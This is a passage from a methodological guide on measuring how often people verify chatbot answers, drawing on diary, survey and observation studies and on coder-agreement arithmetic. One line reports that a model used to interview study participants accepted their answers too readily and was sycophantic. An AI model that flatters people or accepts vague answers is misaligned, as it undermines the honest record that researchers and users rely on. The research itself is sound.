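In another invented episode, the person with the bad back asks three questions and gets three answers containing ten claims in total. The first answer has four claims about ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets, the second has four about how to take ibuprofen, and the third has two about paracetamol. The person looks up the single dose and the daily maximum in the leaflet, finds that both are right, and checks nothing else.

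| Counted per | Checked | Checking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| Answer | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| Episode | 1 of 1 | 100% |

If they had looked up one claim about the dose and one about paracetamol, the rate per claim would still be 20%, but the rate per answer would be 67%. In neither case would they have checked the claim about water tablets, the one that could hurt them. If the first answer had wrongly said that ibuprofen was safe with all blood pressure tablets, they would have missed the error even though the checking rate per episode was 100%.

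The denominator for the second term of the formula should be the number of wrong answers the person read. An answer often mixes right and wrong claims, so it is safest to record checks for each claim and add them up afterwards. A count of episodes can't be broken back down into claims. A claim is a statement that could be true or false on its own and could change what the person does. "Ask a pharmacist" is advice, so it doesn't count. Splitting every answer into claims takes a lot of time, so a team can reasonably do it only for answers that bear on a decision.

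Surveys measure the share of people who check, which can be high even when hardly any answers get checked. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a survey of about 1,000 people, 94.7% said that they checked chatbot answers some of the time, whereas Mittal and colleagues found seven checks in 98 diary entries. The wording of the question matters too. Only 14 people in the survey of 1,000 said that they always verified. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68.0% said that they always verify factual content, but the question was "What kinds of outputs do you always verify?", which assumes that people always verify some kinds.

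People who use chatbots a lot can also dominate a pooled rate. Suppose one person checks something in nine of 90 episodes and another in eight of ten. Pooling the episodes gives a rate of 17%, while averaging the two people's rates gives 45%. The risk formula works per episode, so it uses the pooled rate, but a team that wants to know how many people are in danger needs the average across people, which describes a typical person. In real data the gap can be small. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *The New Shape of Search*, studied people who let a company record their browsing and chatbot use. The records showed no other web activity in 37.8% of the sessions that included a chatbot, or 34.1% when every person counted equally.

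### Choosing a method

No single method shows the whole episode. The sizes and costs below are typical, and individual studies fall well outside them.

| Method | Framing | Checking | Acting | Usual size | Cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diaries | Why people asked, and what they remember typing | Checks that people think worth reporting | Yes, if entries continue until they use the answer | Tens of people for a week or more | Moderate: pay for each entry, daily reading | Small acts that nobody writes down, and people who drop out |
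| Observation | The exact question, with reasons if people think aloud | Visible checks and spoken reasons | Rarely, since the session ends first | 10 to 30 people, an hour or two each | Moderate: a researcher in every session, slow analysis | Quick, silent decisions not to check |
| Workplace ethnography | How deadlines and colleagues shape the question | Checks that colleagues share out among themselves | Yes, within the organisation | One or a few workplaces for months | High: long fieldwork | Private chatbot use, and whether the workplace is typical |
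| Conversation logs | Exactly what people typed, but not what they held back | Only checks inside the chat, such as "are you sure?" | Only if people mention it later | Thousands to millions of chats | Low per chat, but access is hard to get | Everything outside the chat |
| Browsing records | Little, unless the chat text comes too | Pages opened after the answer, but not why | Some online acts, such as a purchase | Hundreds or thousands of people | High to set up, low for each extra day | Phone apps, leaflets and conversations |
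| Experiments | Some, if people write their own questions | Most exact, because the team knows which answers are wrong | Usually a choice on a screen | Hundreds of people, sometimes over a thousand | Low per person, high in design work | Assigned tasks with little at stake |

Grimes, Tang and Russell, in *Query Logs Alone are not Enough*, compared three of these approaches at Google in 2007 and found a trade-off between scale and detail. A researcher who sits with a few dozen people can ask about anything unexpected. A panel that records browsing covers hundreds or thousands of people, but up to half of them can drop out, and it typically covers only one of each person's computers. Query logs are the largest source but the least detailed, because they don't record why people did what they did.

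Google needed people's reasons as well as its logs. Its *ESM Versus Logs* describes an annual study that uses experience sampling, a method closely related to the diary, in which people report over five days what they need and in what circumstances, as those needs arise. *Understanding User Behavior Through Log Data and Analysis* (Dumais, Jeffries and colleagues, 2013) describes logs as traces of behaviour "seen through the lenses of sensors". Those sensors don't record someone unfolding a leaflet in the bathroom to check an answer, so a log that shows no check is weak evidence that there wasn't one.

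The costs differ more than they appear to in the table. Mittal and colleagues offered each diarist up to $105, and 35 of the 80 people they invited finished. Yazan and colleagues paid £12.50 an hour for an experiment that took about 20 minutes, or roughly £5 a person with the small bonuses. A team could therefore pay more than ten participants in an online experiment with the money offered to one diarist. Of the two methods, though, only the diary can show what people do at their own medicine cabinet.

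For the medicine question, an experiment with planted errors would measure the share of errors that survive checking, and a diary would show which checks people make in everyday life and how late they make them. If the diarists mostly ask the chatbot whether it is sure, and the people in the experiment mostly search the web, the experiment probably underestimates that share for everyday life.

### Agreement between coders

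The rules in the table are only useful if two people who apply them separately reach the same result. Teams usually measure this with Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two coders agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders, A and B, each read the same 100 answers and decide whether the person verified them.

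| | B: verified | B: not verified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| A: not verified | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 15 + 70 = 85 of the 100 answers, so observed agreement is 0.85. Coder A says "verified" 20% of the time and coder B 25% of the time. If they chose at random at those rates, they would both say "verified" for 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05 of the answers and both say "not verified" for 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, so chance agreement is 0.65. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57.

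On the most widely used scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". The bands are arbitrary, as *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures* acknowledges while using them to judge how consistently doctors classify broken shoulders. The disagreements themselves are often more informative. Here A would report a checking rate of 20% and B a rate of 25%, and readers of the study should know that the result depends that much on who did the coding.

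Kappa can be low for a rare code even when coders agree on almost every answer. Suppose both coders mark the same one answer in 100 as "only intended", and each also marks two that the other doesn't. They agree on 96 answers, but chance agreement is 0.94, so kappa is only about 0.31. With so few cases, one more shared answer would change it a lot. *Assessing human–nature connection*, a 2026 study that tests a tool for auditing wetlands, reports both kappa and the plain percentage, because kappa can understate agreement and the percentage can overstate it. That is good practice here too, because several of the verification codes will be rare in a small study. In the survey of about 1,000 people, comparing several chatbots was one of the two least common ways of checking.

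Cohen's kappa also assumes that each item belongs to exactly one category, but an answer in this scheme can have several codes. The simplest solution is to treat each code as a separate yes-or-no decision and calculate a kappa for each. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* proposes a modified version, fuzzy kappa, for teams that want a single figure.

Coders should practise on a small sample first. Geng and colleagues tried out their codebook on 5 and then 25 responses per question, and treated frequent use of "Other" as a sign that a code was missing. They then had three AI models from different companies do the coding, with a fourth settling disagreements. The three models' median Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that works for more than two coders, was 0.88. But no human coded a sample for comparison, and Geng and colleagues point out that agreement between models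 shows that the coding is consistent but not that it is right. For example, all three models could code "I made sure it was fine" as a check when the student had only skimmed the answer. Teams that use AI coders should have two people code about a hundred answers by hand and, if possible, ask the participants about the doubtful ones.

Coders also have to agree on episode boundaries. If one coder sees two episodes where the other sees one, their codes can't be matched one to one. If they settle the boundaries together before calculating kappa, it won't reflect this disagreement. Each coder should therefore divide part of the data into episodes alone, and the team should report how often their boundaries differed.

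### Consent and privacy

Chats about medicines often include details about people who haven't agreed to take part in the study. A participant might ask about their mother's tablets, name a colleague who is off sick, or paste in a message from a friend. The team can let participants read their chats and remove parts before handing them over, replace names before any researcher sees the text, and agree not to analyse other people's affairs.

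Iannelli and Ai chose a much stricter approach. They kept the times and lengths of chatbot messages and the domains of the websites people visited, but none of the text, and they scrambled the user identifiers. This protects people well, but researchers can't code the data for framing or tell whether someone visited a health website to check an answer or for another reason. A compromise is to code the chats together with the participant, keep the codes and delete the text.

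Letting participants delete records also creates a gap in the data. Yazan and colleagues' browser extension showed participants which web addresses it had recorded and let them remove any of them. This is fair to participants and probably makes people more willing to install the extension. But if people remove the pages that embarrass them, the missing records aren't a random sample. The extension could record how many addresses each person deleted without keeping the addresses themselves.

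A chat log without names may not identify anybody, but the same log linked to pharmacy records or a staff list probably will. Participants should agree to each link separately and should know the last date they can withdraw. Geng and colleagues linked students' surveys to their exam marks. Before releasing the data, they removed personal details from the written answers, gave only the quarter of the class that each student's exam result fell in, and put the written answers in a separate file that outsiders can't match to the results. Outsiders therefore can't test whether students who described careful checking did better in the exams.

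Consent is harder to interpret when the person asking for it has power over the person giving it. The lead researcher in that study also taught one of the classes, and students got a homework bonus point for filling in the survey. The team told students that taking part wouldn't affect their grades and collected the course records only after grades were final. Of the 187 students who completed a survey, 107 consented to the use of their data, which suggests that students felt free to refuse. But the 80 who didn't consent may well have used AI differently from those who did.

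Employees risk more than students, because they could be fired for admitting that they pasted an unchecked AI answer into a client's report. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers should have the employer agree in writing that it won't see individual data or learn who took part. They should recruit without going through line managers, and report results only for groups large enough that no member can be identified. If the employer won't agree, the researchers should look for another workplace.

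The team also has to decide in advance what to do if a participant is about to be hurt. A researcher who sees someone reach for the wrong tablets, for example, has to speak up. The coders then record the intervention and leave the episode out of the survival rate.

### Telling people what the study is about

Reactivity is a change in people's behaviour caused by being studied. Grimes and colleagues noted that people with a researcher beside them may choose searches that seem more worthwhile or that they expect to succeed at, and may behave differently even when only software is recording them. Checking is especially prone to reactivity because most people think they ought to do it. A diary question such as "Did you check the answer?", repeated every evening, also reminds people to check.

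Teams can avoid much of the problem by describing the study truthfully but broadly, as research on how people look for information with chatbots, and by asking "What did you do next?" Visani Scozzi and colleagues did something similar, telling participants about the focus on verification only at the debriefing. This seems acceptable when the risks are small and people can withdraw their data once they know. Even then, participants should always know exactly what the team collects, including any recordings. In a workplace, where an honest answer could get someone into trouble, people need to know before they start that the study is about checking.

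A team can also measure reactivity by telling a random half of the participants that the study is about checking and comparing the two halves, though with 35 diarists only a very large difference would be detectable. Data donation, in which people download their own chatbot history and give it to researchers, allows another comparison because it includes chats from before participants had heard of the study. If people ask "are you sure?" twice as often in the first week of the study as in the month before it, the study has probably changed their behaviour, and they may be doing more of other kinds of checking too.

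## Diary studies

A diary study asks people to write down, over days or weeks, what they tried to find out and what they did about it. It can record someone reading a leaflet at midnight or ringing the pharmacist in the morning, but only if they remember doing it and think it worth mentioning, so the researcher's job is largely to make both likely.

### When people write

The most direct rule is to have participants write an entry after every use of a chatbot. In *One Is Not Enough*, Pyo, Lee and colleagues (2026) had ten people who regularly used at least two AI models fill in a short web form each time they used one, for four days. They sent in 129 entries, about three per person per day. That looks low for a group in which one person spent over $10 a day on AI, so people probably skipped some uses or put a whole session into one entry.

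In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) asked participants to write a diary entry within a few hours of each conversation in which they had turned to AI for emotional support. The two-week study required at least three entries. Of the 32 people who started, 24 finished, and they wrote 92 entries, just under four each. They may have had only about that many such conversations, or they may have stopped recording them soon after reaching the minimum.

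Experience sampling signals people at random moments and asks what they are doing or have just done, instead of relying on them to start an entry. Chatbot episodes are short, so random signals rarely catch them. Someone who has three ten-minute episodes in a 16-hour day will be in one of them at about 3% of signals. *To Stop or Not to Stop* (2026), a two-week study of phone use, sent about 15 signals a day. At that rate, such a person would report being in an episode six or seven times in the fortnight if they answered every signal. The study treated a response rate of 50% as acceptable, which could halve that number. *Living the Novel* (2025), which tested chatbots built from novels, sent only two or three signals a day for five days, which would catch such a person less than once on average. Its surveys therefore asked whether people had used the system recently, so the method again depended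 on memory.

The easiest time to write an entry is the end of the day, but people have forgotten more by then. Daily rating scales are even quicker but lose all the detail. *How generative AI becomes embedded in design learning* had students rate their AI use on five items a day for 14 teaching days. The ratings measure how much students used AI, but don't distinguish those who compared and revised its output from those who just accepted it.

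Some teams combine reports of single interactions with daily questions. In *Say It My Way*, blind users of an app that describes images submitted at least 25 interactions over ten days, giving a link, their goal and any time pressure for each. They also answered a few questions each evening. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) let people choose important moments from their whole relationship with an AI companion instead of making daily entries. This suits turning points, which can come at any time, but it can't measure how often people check answers, because participants choose what to report.

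A diary study of medicine questions would probably work best with an entry after each question, an evening reminder for anything missed, and one follow-up the next day.

### What to ask

| Question | What it tells the coders |
|---|---|
| What were you in the middle of when you asked? | The work task, and any time pressure |
| What did you ask? Please attach a screenshot. | The framing, in the person's exact words |
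| What happened after you read the answer? | Checks and actions, in order |
| Is this finished for you? If not, what is left? | Open episodes, and checks they only intend to make |
| The next day: what has happened since? | Deferred checks, and whether they came too late |

None of these questions mentions checking. The third lets people say they did nothing without making that sound like a failure. Teams are most likely to leave out the last question, although it is the only one that can show whether a promised check happened.

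Open questions take longer to code than tick-boxes, but *Capturing Inner Experience At Scale* (2026) warns that researchers who sample experience risk finding the structure they built into their own instruments. If a diary lists six ways to verify an answer, participants will tend to report those six.

Screenshots show exactly what the person typed, which the person may misremember an hour later. They also give the team a record to check the diary entries against. Volpato and colleagues made uploading the transcript optional and still received 75 transcripts for 92 entries. A diary that relies on screenshots takes more effort, though, and some people who left Mittal and colleagues' study said that uploading them was difficult.

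A chatbot can also collect the diary entries. In *Autoethnographic Insights from Neurodivergent GAI “Power Users”*, a team of neurodivergent researchers recorded their own AI use for a month by talking to a custom chatbot that asked scripted questions. They then shared a link to that conversation and, if they wished, to the one that had prompted it. This is convenient, and a chatbot could immediately ask what someone meant by "looked it up". But it could also make the entries worse by accepting vague answers such as "I made sure it was fine". *Capturing Inner Experience At Scale* describes a first attempt at having a model interview people in the style of an expert. The model accepted their answers too readily and was sycophantic.

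### Reading the entries and closing the study

Somebody on the team should read the entries every day, while participants can still add what is missing. Mittal and colleagues did this, praised good entries, suggested improvements to others and sent friendly reminders in the evening. They let people miss up to two days in a row. In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) followed 25 patients in China for four weeks as they consulted chatbots about their health, and contacted anyone who had missed more than three days in a row.

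Feedback on diary entries teaches participants what the researchers like to read. If a reviewer praises an entry that describes a careful check, the next entry may well describe another one. It is safer to send every participant the same request, such as "please say what you did next".

Cao and colleagues went further and gave no corrections during the four weeks, whatever the chatbots said. They had warned participants at the start that the tools don't replace medical care. Withholding corrections keeps the record natural, but researchers still have a duty to step in when somebody is about to be hurt.

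Interviewers should ask about checking directly in the closing interview, when the question can no longer distort diary entries. Cao and colleagues interviewed each patient for 30 to 90 minutes, using particular entries as prompts. *To Stop or Not to Stop* did more to help people remember, rebuilding selected phone sessions from the software's records and showing each person a minute-by-minute table and plot of the apps they had used. For a study of checking, interviewers should go through the episodes that are still open, the checks that people intended but did not make, and a few entries drawn at random. Without the random entries, the interview will mostly cover memorable days.

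### ChatGPT against Google over eight days

Most diary studies have no comparison group, but Mittal, Blodgett and Liao randomly assigned 80 people with a moderate knowledge of nutrition to learn more about it with either ChatGPT or Google Search. The Google group added "-ai" to every search to remove Google's AI summaries, and the researchers checked the screenshots for this. On each of eight weekdays, participants got a subtopic, such as how to read a nutrition label. They spent at least ten minutes learning about it with their assigned tool, then wrote for at least 20 minutes about how they had done so. At the end they took a knowledge test.

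In the ChatGPT group, 14 of 40 people finished the study, compared with 21 of 40 in the Google group. The researchers set aside the first day's entries as practice and coded the remaining 98 from the ChatGPT group and 140 from the Google group using Ellis's information-seeking behaviours.

| Mentioned in the entry | ChatGPT (98 entries) | Google (140 entries) |
|---|---|---|
| Started with a narrow question | 32 | 5 |
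| Browsed with no specific need | 9 | 62 |
| Chose sources by their credibility | 0 | 43 |
| Checked against another source | 3 | 27 |
| Checked against prior knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Meant to check, with no check reported | 3 | 0 |
| Finished satisfied | 86 | 125 |

People using ChatGPT often began with personal details, for example by giving their height and weight and asking how much protein they should eat. People using Google tended to begin with the general question. The two groups were about equally satisfied (88% and 89% of entries), although one group reported far less checking.

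The counts partly reflect what each tool makes easy. A page of search results lists several sources together, while ChatGPT has already selected what to show. A designer would want to know whether people are careless or the tool gives them nothing to compare. The distinction matters less to the person relying on the answer, because an error goes unnoticed either way.

The diary also undercounts checks. Its prompts asked what people had tried, what they had learned, what had been unsatisfying and how they had dealt with that, but never whether they had checked anything. This is a good way to avoid suggesting checks to participants, but an entry that doesn't mention a check doesn't prove there was none. The undercount may be larger for ChatGPT, because people would probably report visiting four websites but may not think of glancing at a cereal box as part of the search. The codes for verification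 also covered only other sources and prior knowledge, so asking ChatGPT whether it was sure wouldn't have counted as a check.

The tasks were also assigned and had little at stake. Mittal and colleagues expect more checking in areas such as healthcare. They also asked participants to describe one other thing they had looked up each day, but didn't analyse those answers in the paper, which is a pity because they are the closest thing in the study to ordinary episodes.

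### The test scores and the dropouts

On the final test, scored out of 17, the ChatGPT group averaged 11.62 and the Google group 12.86. Mittal and colleagues report that the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069) but describe a trend towards worse learning with ChatGPT.

The reported p-value of 0.069 matches a one-sided test, which counts only results in which ChatGPT users do worse. Such a test is fair when researchers have a firm reason to rule out the other direction, but the study's research question, how AI tools affect people's learning, did not specify a direction. With a test statistic of −1.523 and groups of this size, a two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.14. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.4 points in ChatGPT's favour to 2.9 points in Google's.

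They also compared the groups on each of the nine multiple-choice questions and found differences on two. The more informative difference was on a question about reading a yogurt label, because participants had also answered it before the study. In the ChatGPT group, nine of 14 answered correctly before the study and eight did after. In the Google group, the number rose from 13 of 21 to 20. On the other question, which compared animal and plant protein, three of 14 ChatGPT users answered correctly, against 12 of 21 Google users. The p-values were 0.01 and 0.04, and neither difference would remain significant after a standard correction for testing nine questions.

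The diaries suggest a possible reason for the result on the label question. Some ChatGPT users wrote that they had wanted real labels to practise on but hadn't been given any, and one fetched products from the pantry. This explanation is plausible and could be tested in a bigger study. Test scores alone wouldn't have suggested it.

Dropout is a more serious problem than the p-value. The ChatGPT group lost 65% of its members and the Google group 48%. Some left because they found the writing or the screenshots difficult, and the researchers removed others who kept sending poor entries. Random assignment made the two groups comparable among the original 80 people, but not necessarily among the 35 who stayed.

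The direction of the resulting bias is hard to guess. People who quit rather than write for 20 minutes may also be less likely to check answers. If so, the people who finished check more than most people do, especially in the ChatGPT group, which lost more members. The true gap in checking would then be wider than the table suggests. But the people who quit the ChatGPT group may have been those who distrusted ChatGPT and would have checked it, in which case the true gap would be narrower.

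### What 98 entries are worth

The 98 entries came from 14 people, seven from each, and entries by the same person resemble one another. Someone who checks on Monday is more likely than average to check on Tuesday. So 98 entries carry less information than one entry each from 98 people. The usual correction is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of entries per person, and ρ is the correlation between two entries by the same person. If ρ is 0, entries by one person are no more alike than entries by strangers. If it is 1, all of a person's entries are the same. With seven entries each and a correlation of 0.3:

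design effect = 1 + 6 × 0.3 = 2.8

98 / 2.8 = 35

The 98 entries are therefore equivalent to about 35 independent ones. This assumes a correlation of 0.3, since the study doesn't report one. A correlation of 0.1 would give about 61 independent entries, and 0.6 would give about 21.

The formula also shows why it is better to recruit more people than to run a longer diary. If ρ is 0.3, 420 entries are equivalent to about 43 independent entries when 14 people write 30 each, but to 150 when 60 people write seven each. However long the diary runs, 14 people can never supply the equivalent of more than about 47. On the same assumption, Cao and colleagues' 587 entries from 25 patients are equivalent to about 76 independent entries, and Volpato and colleagues' 92 entries from 24 people to about 50, so collecting more than six times as many entries increased the effective number by only about half.

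A second test counts people rather than entries, so it needs no assumption about ρ. The three ChatGPT entries that mention another source came from two participants. The 27 Google entries that do so came from at least four participants, because nobody had more than seven entries in the analysis, and at most from all 21. If they came from four, then two of 14 ChatGPT users and four of 21 Google users checked another source at least once, which is a small difference. If they came from most of the 21, the difference is very large. The published table would have shown which is true if it had given the number of people beside each number of entries.

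The evidence for the credibility finding is stronger. None of the 14 ChatGPT users mentioned credibility, and at least seven of the 21 Google users must have written the 43 entries that did. Even if only seven did, a difference that large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

Mittal and colleagues say that their counts should not be read as quantitative measurements, and this arithmetic supports them. It is fair to conclude that people who learned with ChatGPT left the choice of sources to it, and they probably checked less too. But 3% of entries should not be used as a checking rate in the risk formula, especially as the study did not record which answers were wrong.

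### Asking about one remembered occasion

A critical-incident survey is like a diary with a single entry. It asks people to recall one specific occasion and describe what they did, which is much easier to answer accurately than "how often do you check?" It takes only minutes, so it avoids the dropout of a diary study that runs for weeks, and a team can reach hundreds of people.

The best-known example for AI is *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers asked 319 people who used AI at work at least weekly for three real examples each: one of creating something, one of finding or working with information and one of getting advice. For each example, people described the goal, the tool and how they had used it, rated their confidence in the AI and in themselves, and said whether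 they had thought critically about the task. The researchers kept 936 examples, and people reported critical thinking in 555 (59%).

The researchers counted setting a clear goal, improving a prompt and fixing the tone of an email as critical thinking, along with verification, so their figure for critical thinking isn't a checking rate either. Of the 319 people, 114 described comparing the output with outside sources or their own expertise, and 23 described looking at the sources the AI had cited. The rate per example is 12% if each of the 114 did so in only one of their examples, and 36% if they did so in all three. Even the lower figure is above the 7% of ChatGPT entries in which Mittal and colleagues found a check of either kind.

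The survey's design probably explains some of the difference. Before asking for examples, Lee and colleagues showed participants what critical thinking with AI looks like, including checking that a piece of code is accurate, so that people would recognise it in their own work. But this also showed them what a good answer would be. Participants could choose their own examples, so they may have picked uses that they remembered well or were proud of.

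The reasons people gave are more useful than the percentages. Forty-four said they lacked time, including one in sales who had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job. Fifty-eight described obstacles to inspecting the output, such as not knowing the subject well enough. Eleven didn't see checking the output as part of their job, including one who wrote marketing material that another part of the team would verify. Each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking. The statistical model gave each person their own baseline to account for having three examples per person. This analysis can't show whether trust makes people think less or both depend on something else, such as how easy the task is.

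O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, adapted the format for scientists who write code, with one example per person and a plainer question: "How did you determine if the output of the generative AI tool was acceptable?" The question still assumes that they had some way of judging the output, but it doesn't suggest one. Of 506 usable accounts, 52.8% described running the code, 8.9% consulting documentation or another reference, 2.0% asking another person and 0.4% trying a second AI.

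The coders recorded only what people wrote. If a scientist mentioned looking at the finished graph, the coders didn't record that they had run the program, although they must have run it. The percentages are therefore minimums. People's confidence in their evaluation had no reliable link with the methods they reported, so a survey can't use confidence as a stand-in for checking.

Code is unusually easy to check because people have to run it to use it, and a crash reveals an error, although code can also run and give the wrong number. But nobody should test advice about medicines by taking them. A critical-incident survey about medicines would do best to ask about the last time the person put such a question to a chatbot, rather than for "an example", and then ask what happened after they read the answer. The last time is closer to a random sample of their experience than an occasion they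 choose.

### How a bad diary study shows itself

Shorter entries are the easiest sign of fatigue to measure. Suppose the typical entry shrinks from 120 words in the first week to 40 in the second, and reported checks halve. People may be checking less, or just writing less. If mentions of details unrelated to checking, such as where people started their search, also halve, the cause is probably fatigue.

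Uneven diaries are common. In *A pilot study of human–AI conversational interaction and its impact on loneliness*, participants kept their journals with varying regularity, which made the data less consistent. Cao and colleagues recruited 42 patients, lost seven, and excluded ten more because their entries were consistently too brief or irrelevant. Such exclusions make the remaining diaries richer, but people who write little may also check little, so a study that measures checking should report its results with and without the excluded participants. Choosing interviewees can skew the sample in the same way. *To Stop or Not to Stop* invited only people who had answered more than half of the signals and hadn't given nearly the same rating every time. This gives better interviews, but with a more conscientious group than the one that started the study.

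The second sign is entries written by AI, a temptation for people who use chatbots daily and get paid per entry. Mittal and colleagues told participants not to do it, disabled copying and pasting in the form, and read every entry, but participants could still retype a chatbot's text. Reviewers can look for entries that are fluent but contain no particulars, that suddenly change style, or that don't match the screenshot. A good writer can honestly produce a fluent entry without particulars, so it is better to ask the person about the episode than to throw the entry out. Cao and colleagues offered voice input for the open questions, which is less work than typing and so removes one reason to use a chatbot.

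The third is people doing more because the study asks about it, and payment can cause this as easily as questions can. Cao and colleagues paid $1.50 for each entry that described a consultation with a chatbot or a clinician, and nothing for a day marked "No consultation today". Their 25 patients reported consultations on 587 of a possible 700 days, or 84%. The patients had active health problems, several of them serious, so the figure could be right. But the team had also given them a list of chatbots to try and a reason to use one every day. Paying the same for days without a consultation would remove the doubt and add about $170 to the cost of the whole study.

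A rate of reported checking that climbs over the first days is a warning sign. Here too, researchers can split participants into random halves and ask only one half "Did you check the answer?" from the second week. If reported checks rise only in that half, the question might have made people check more, or just mention checks they were already making. Researchers can't tell which happened from the diary, but they sometimes can by observing participants in person or recording the pages they open.

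## Observing people on their own tasks

A diary contains only the checks that people remember and think worth reporting. A researcher who watches the screen also sees links that someone opens for just a few seconds. General statements about checking are even vaguer than diaries. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify what an LLM tells them, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) warns that such reports can be unreliable, so its researchers watched software developers work with their usual AI tools.

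The standard method is a single session of about an hour, often over a video call. The participant works on a real task with a chatbot and says what they are thinking as they go (thinking aloud). The researcher records the screen, asks about decisions as they happen, and interviews the participant at the end.

### Running a session

Recruiting is awkward because participants must have a task of their own before the study begins. Visani Scozzi and colleagues looked for academics who already planned to use a chatbot for research and asked each to submit two or three possible tasks. They ruled out programming, translation and creative writing, as well as tasks that offered little to verify. This screening avoids wasted sessions, but the share of participants who check answers in such a study can't be generalized to all chatbot use.

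A team studying questions about medicines could recruit people who have just started a new prescription and expect to look something up. Scheduled video calls would still miss unplanned questions, such as one that someone with a bad back has at 11.40 pm.

The wording of the instructions affects what people do. In *This is What I'm Doing and Why*, Makri, Blandford and Cox (2010) asked 22 lawyers in London to find information that they needed, or had recently needed, for their work. Even this broad request encouraged the lawyers to search, and the sessions showed little of how they used what they found. The researchers partly made up for this gap with closing questions, such as what a lawyer would do next with the cases they had just printed. For a study of checking, "do whatever you would normally do with this question" is probably a safer instruction than "find out".

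People also need to learn how to think aloud. In *Data Discovery using LLMs* (2025), participants first practised on a small task, and the interviewer then stayed silent except to remind them to keep talking. The lawyers could practise too, but none wanted to. In later studies, Makri and colleagues gave only a 10-to-15-second demonstration, which seems enough for most adults.

The researchers also intervened more. When a lawyer went quiet while reading, asking "what are you doing now?" got them talking again. When one drifted into general description, asking "could you show me what you did?" brought them back to the task. Some answers corrected the researchers' assumptions. One researcher asked a tax lawyer whether he had compared four search results and picked the most promising, but he had judged each one in turn. The question was leading, and a more agreeable participant might have said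 yes.

Notes and transcripts should record what people did without interpreting it. When a lawyer searched for "undue inflence", the transcript recorded the words he typed and the lack of results, but not that a spelling mistake had spoiled the search. "Opens the second link, scrolls, closes it after six seconds" is better than "checks the source", because the person may have been looking for a phone number, and the researcher can ask about that.

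The developers in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* also had to explain, fix or change part of their program midway through the session, as if this were a natural next step. This shows whether people understand what they have accepted. With someone asking about ibuprofen, the researcher could instead ask what they are going to take tonight and why.

### Self-chosen or assigned tasks

People search differently when the question is their own. Russell and Grimes, in *Assigned tasks are not the same as self-chosen Web search tasks*, had 401 people do both assigned and self-chosen searches at home in 2005. Self-chosen searches took 287 seconds on average, and assigned ones took 154. In their own searches, people typed fewer distinct queries (1.36 against 1.83) but pressed the back button twice as often, which suggests that they explored the results more. Part of the gap may come from the type of search,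 since the assigned tasks were about local shops, products and images, while the self-chosen ones could be about anything.

Self-chosen tasks also have real stakes, unlike the assigned ones in Mittal and colleagues' diary study. People bring what they already know about the subject to the tasks they choose, and that knowledge matters a lot for checking.

The drawback is that no two participants do the same task. If ten of 16 people check something, the other six may be careless, or their tasks may have given them nothing worth checking. The researcher usually doesn't know the right answers, so can't say which answers were wrong or how many errors participants missed. An expert could grade the answers afterwards, but each participant gets only a handful in half an hour of work.

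A reasonable compromise is to give each participant 30 minutes on their own task and then 10 minutes on a shared task with a known answer. Their own task should come first, because a wrong answer in the shared task could make them more wary.

### What made 16 researchers check

Visani Scozzi and colleagues studied 11 PhD students and five postdocs in fields from law to game studies. Each worked for 30 minutes, mostly with GPT-4o, and then answered questions for about 15 minutes. Three people did two tasks, for a total of 19 tasks. The type of task was one of seven factors that influenced whether participants checked the AI's answers.

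| Type of task | Tasks | What people tended to do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding literature | 4 | Followed links or searched elsewhere, because they distrusted the chatbot's references |
| Generating ideas | 3 | Judged whether the ideas were relevant. Two people didn't check the sources, and one was strict |
| Answering a question | 5 | Got their answer first and often left the sources for later |
| Summarising a paper | 4 | Checked some points if they knew the paper, and often accepted the summary if they didn't |
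| Finding out how to do something | 3 | Relied on what they knew and waited until they would try the method. One looked for more sources |

The row on summaries is worrying because the people most likely to check a summary already knew the paper and so had the least need to check. They checked because they were the ones who noticed that something looked off.

The second factor was how important checking seemed. People were stricter about research than about everyday questions, and one was stricter about core work such as writing than about side tasks. The third was how the effort of checking compared with the benefit. Six people noticed an inaccuracy and left it uncorrected.

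The fourth was how accurate the answer looked. People became suspicious when a summary didn't sound like the paper's authors, when it merged two items of a list, or when it made a bold claim without a reference. References in a proper academic format reassured some of them and made others wary. Lack of knowledge also had opposite effects on one participant, who was new to a method for evaluating projects. They looked for sources because they didn't know the field, but then accepted an unfamiliar term as useful because they had never heard of it.

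The fifth factor was trust in the chatbot, which could change within minutes. One participant had received inaccurate quotations before, so they looked up the second of four in the original paper. Its two halves were in separate sentences of the same paragraph, and the chatbot had apparently joined them. The participant excused this small fault, decided that the quotation was correct, and didn't check the other three.

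Visani Scozzi and colleagues call the sixth factor the illusion of relevance. The chatbots often began by rephrasing the request, so people assumed that the rest of the answer would match it. The seventh factor was whether the conversation still made sense. One person asked for papers on storytelling in health research and got a second answer that ignored storytelling. Suspecting their prompt was to blame, they reread it and found that the first answer had mentioned storytelling at the top but suggested no papers about it. Rereading like this takes effort, but it tests whether the answer fits the question. An accurate answer can still be off topic, so coders should count these checks separately from checks of accuracy.

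The seven factors are worth asking about in a bigger study. This one, with 16 people and 19 different tasks, can't show which factor matters most.

### How their checks failed

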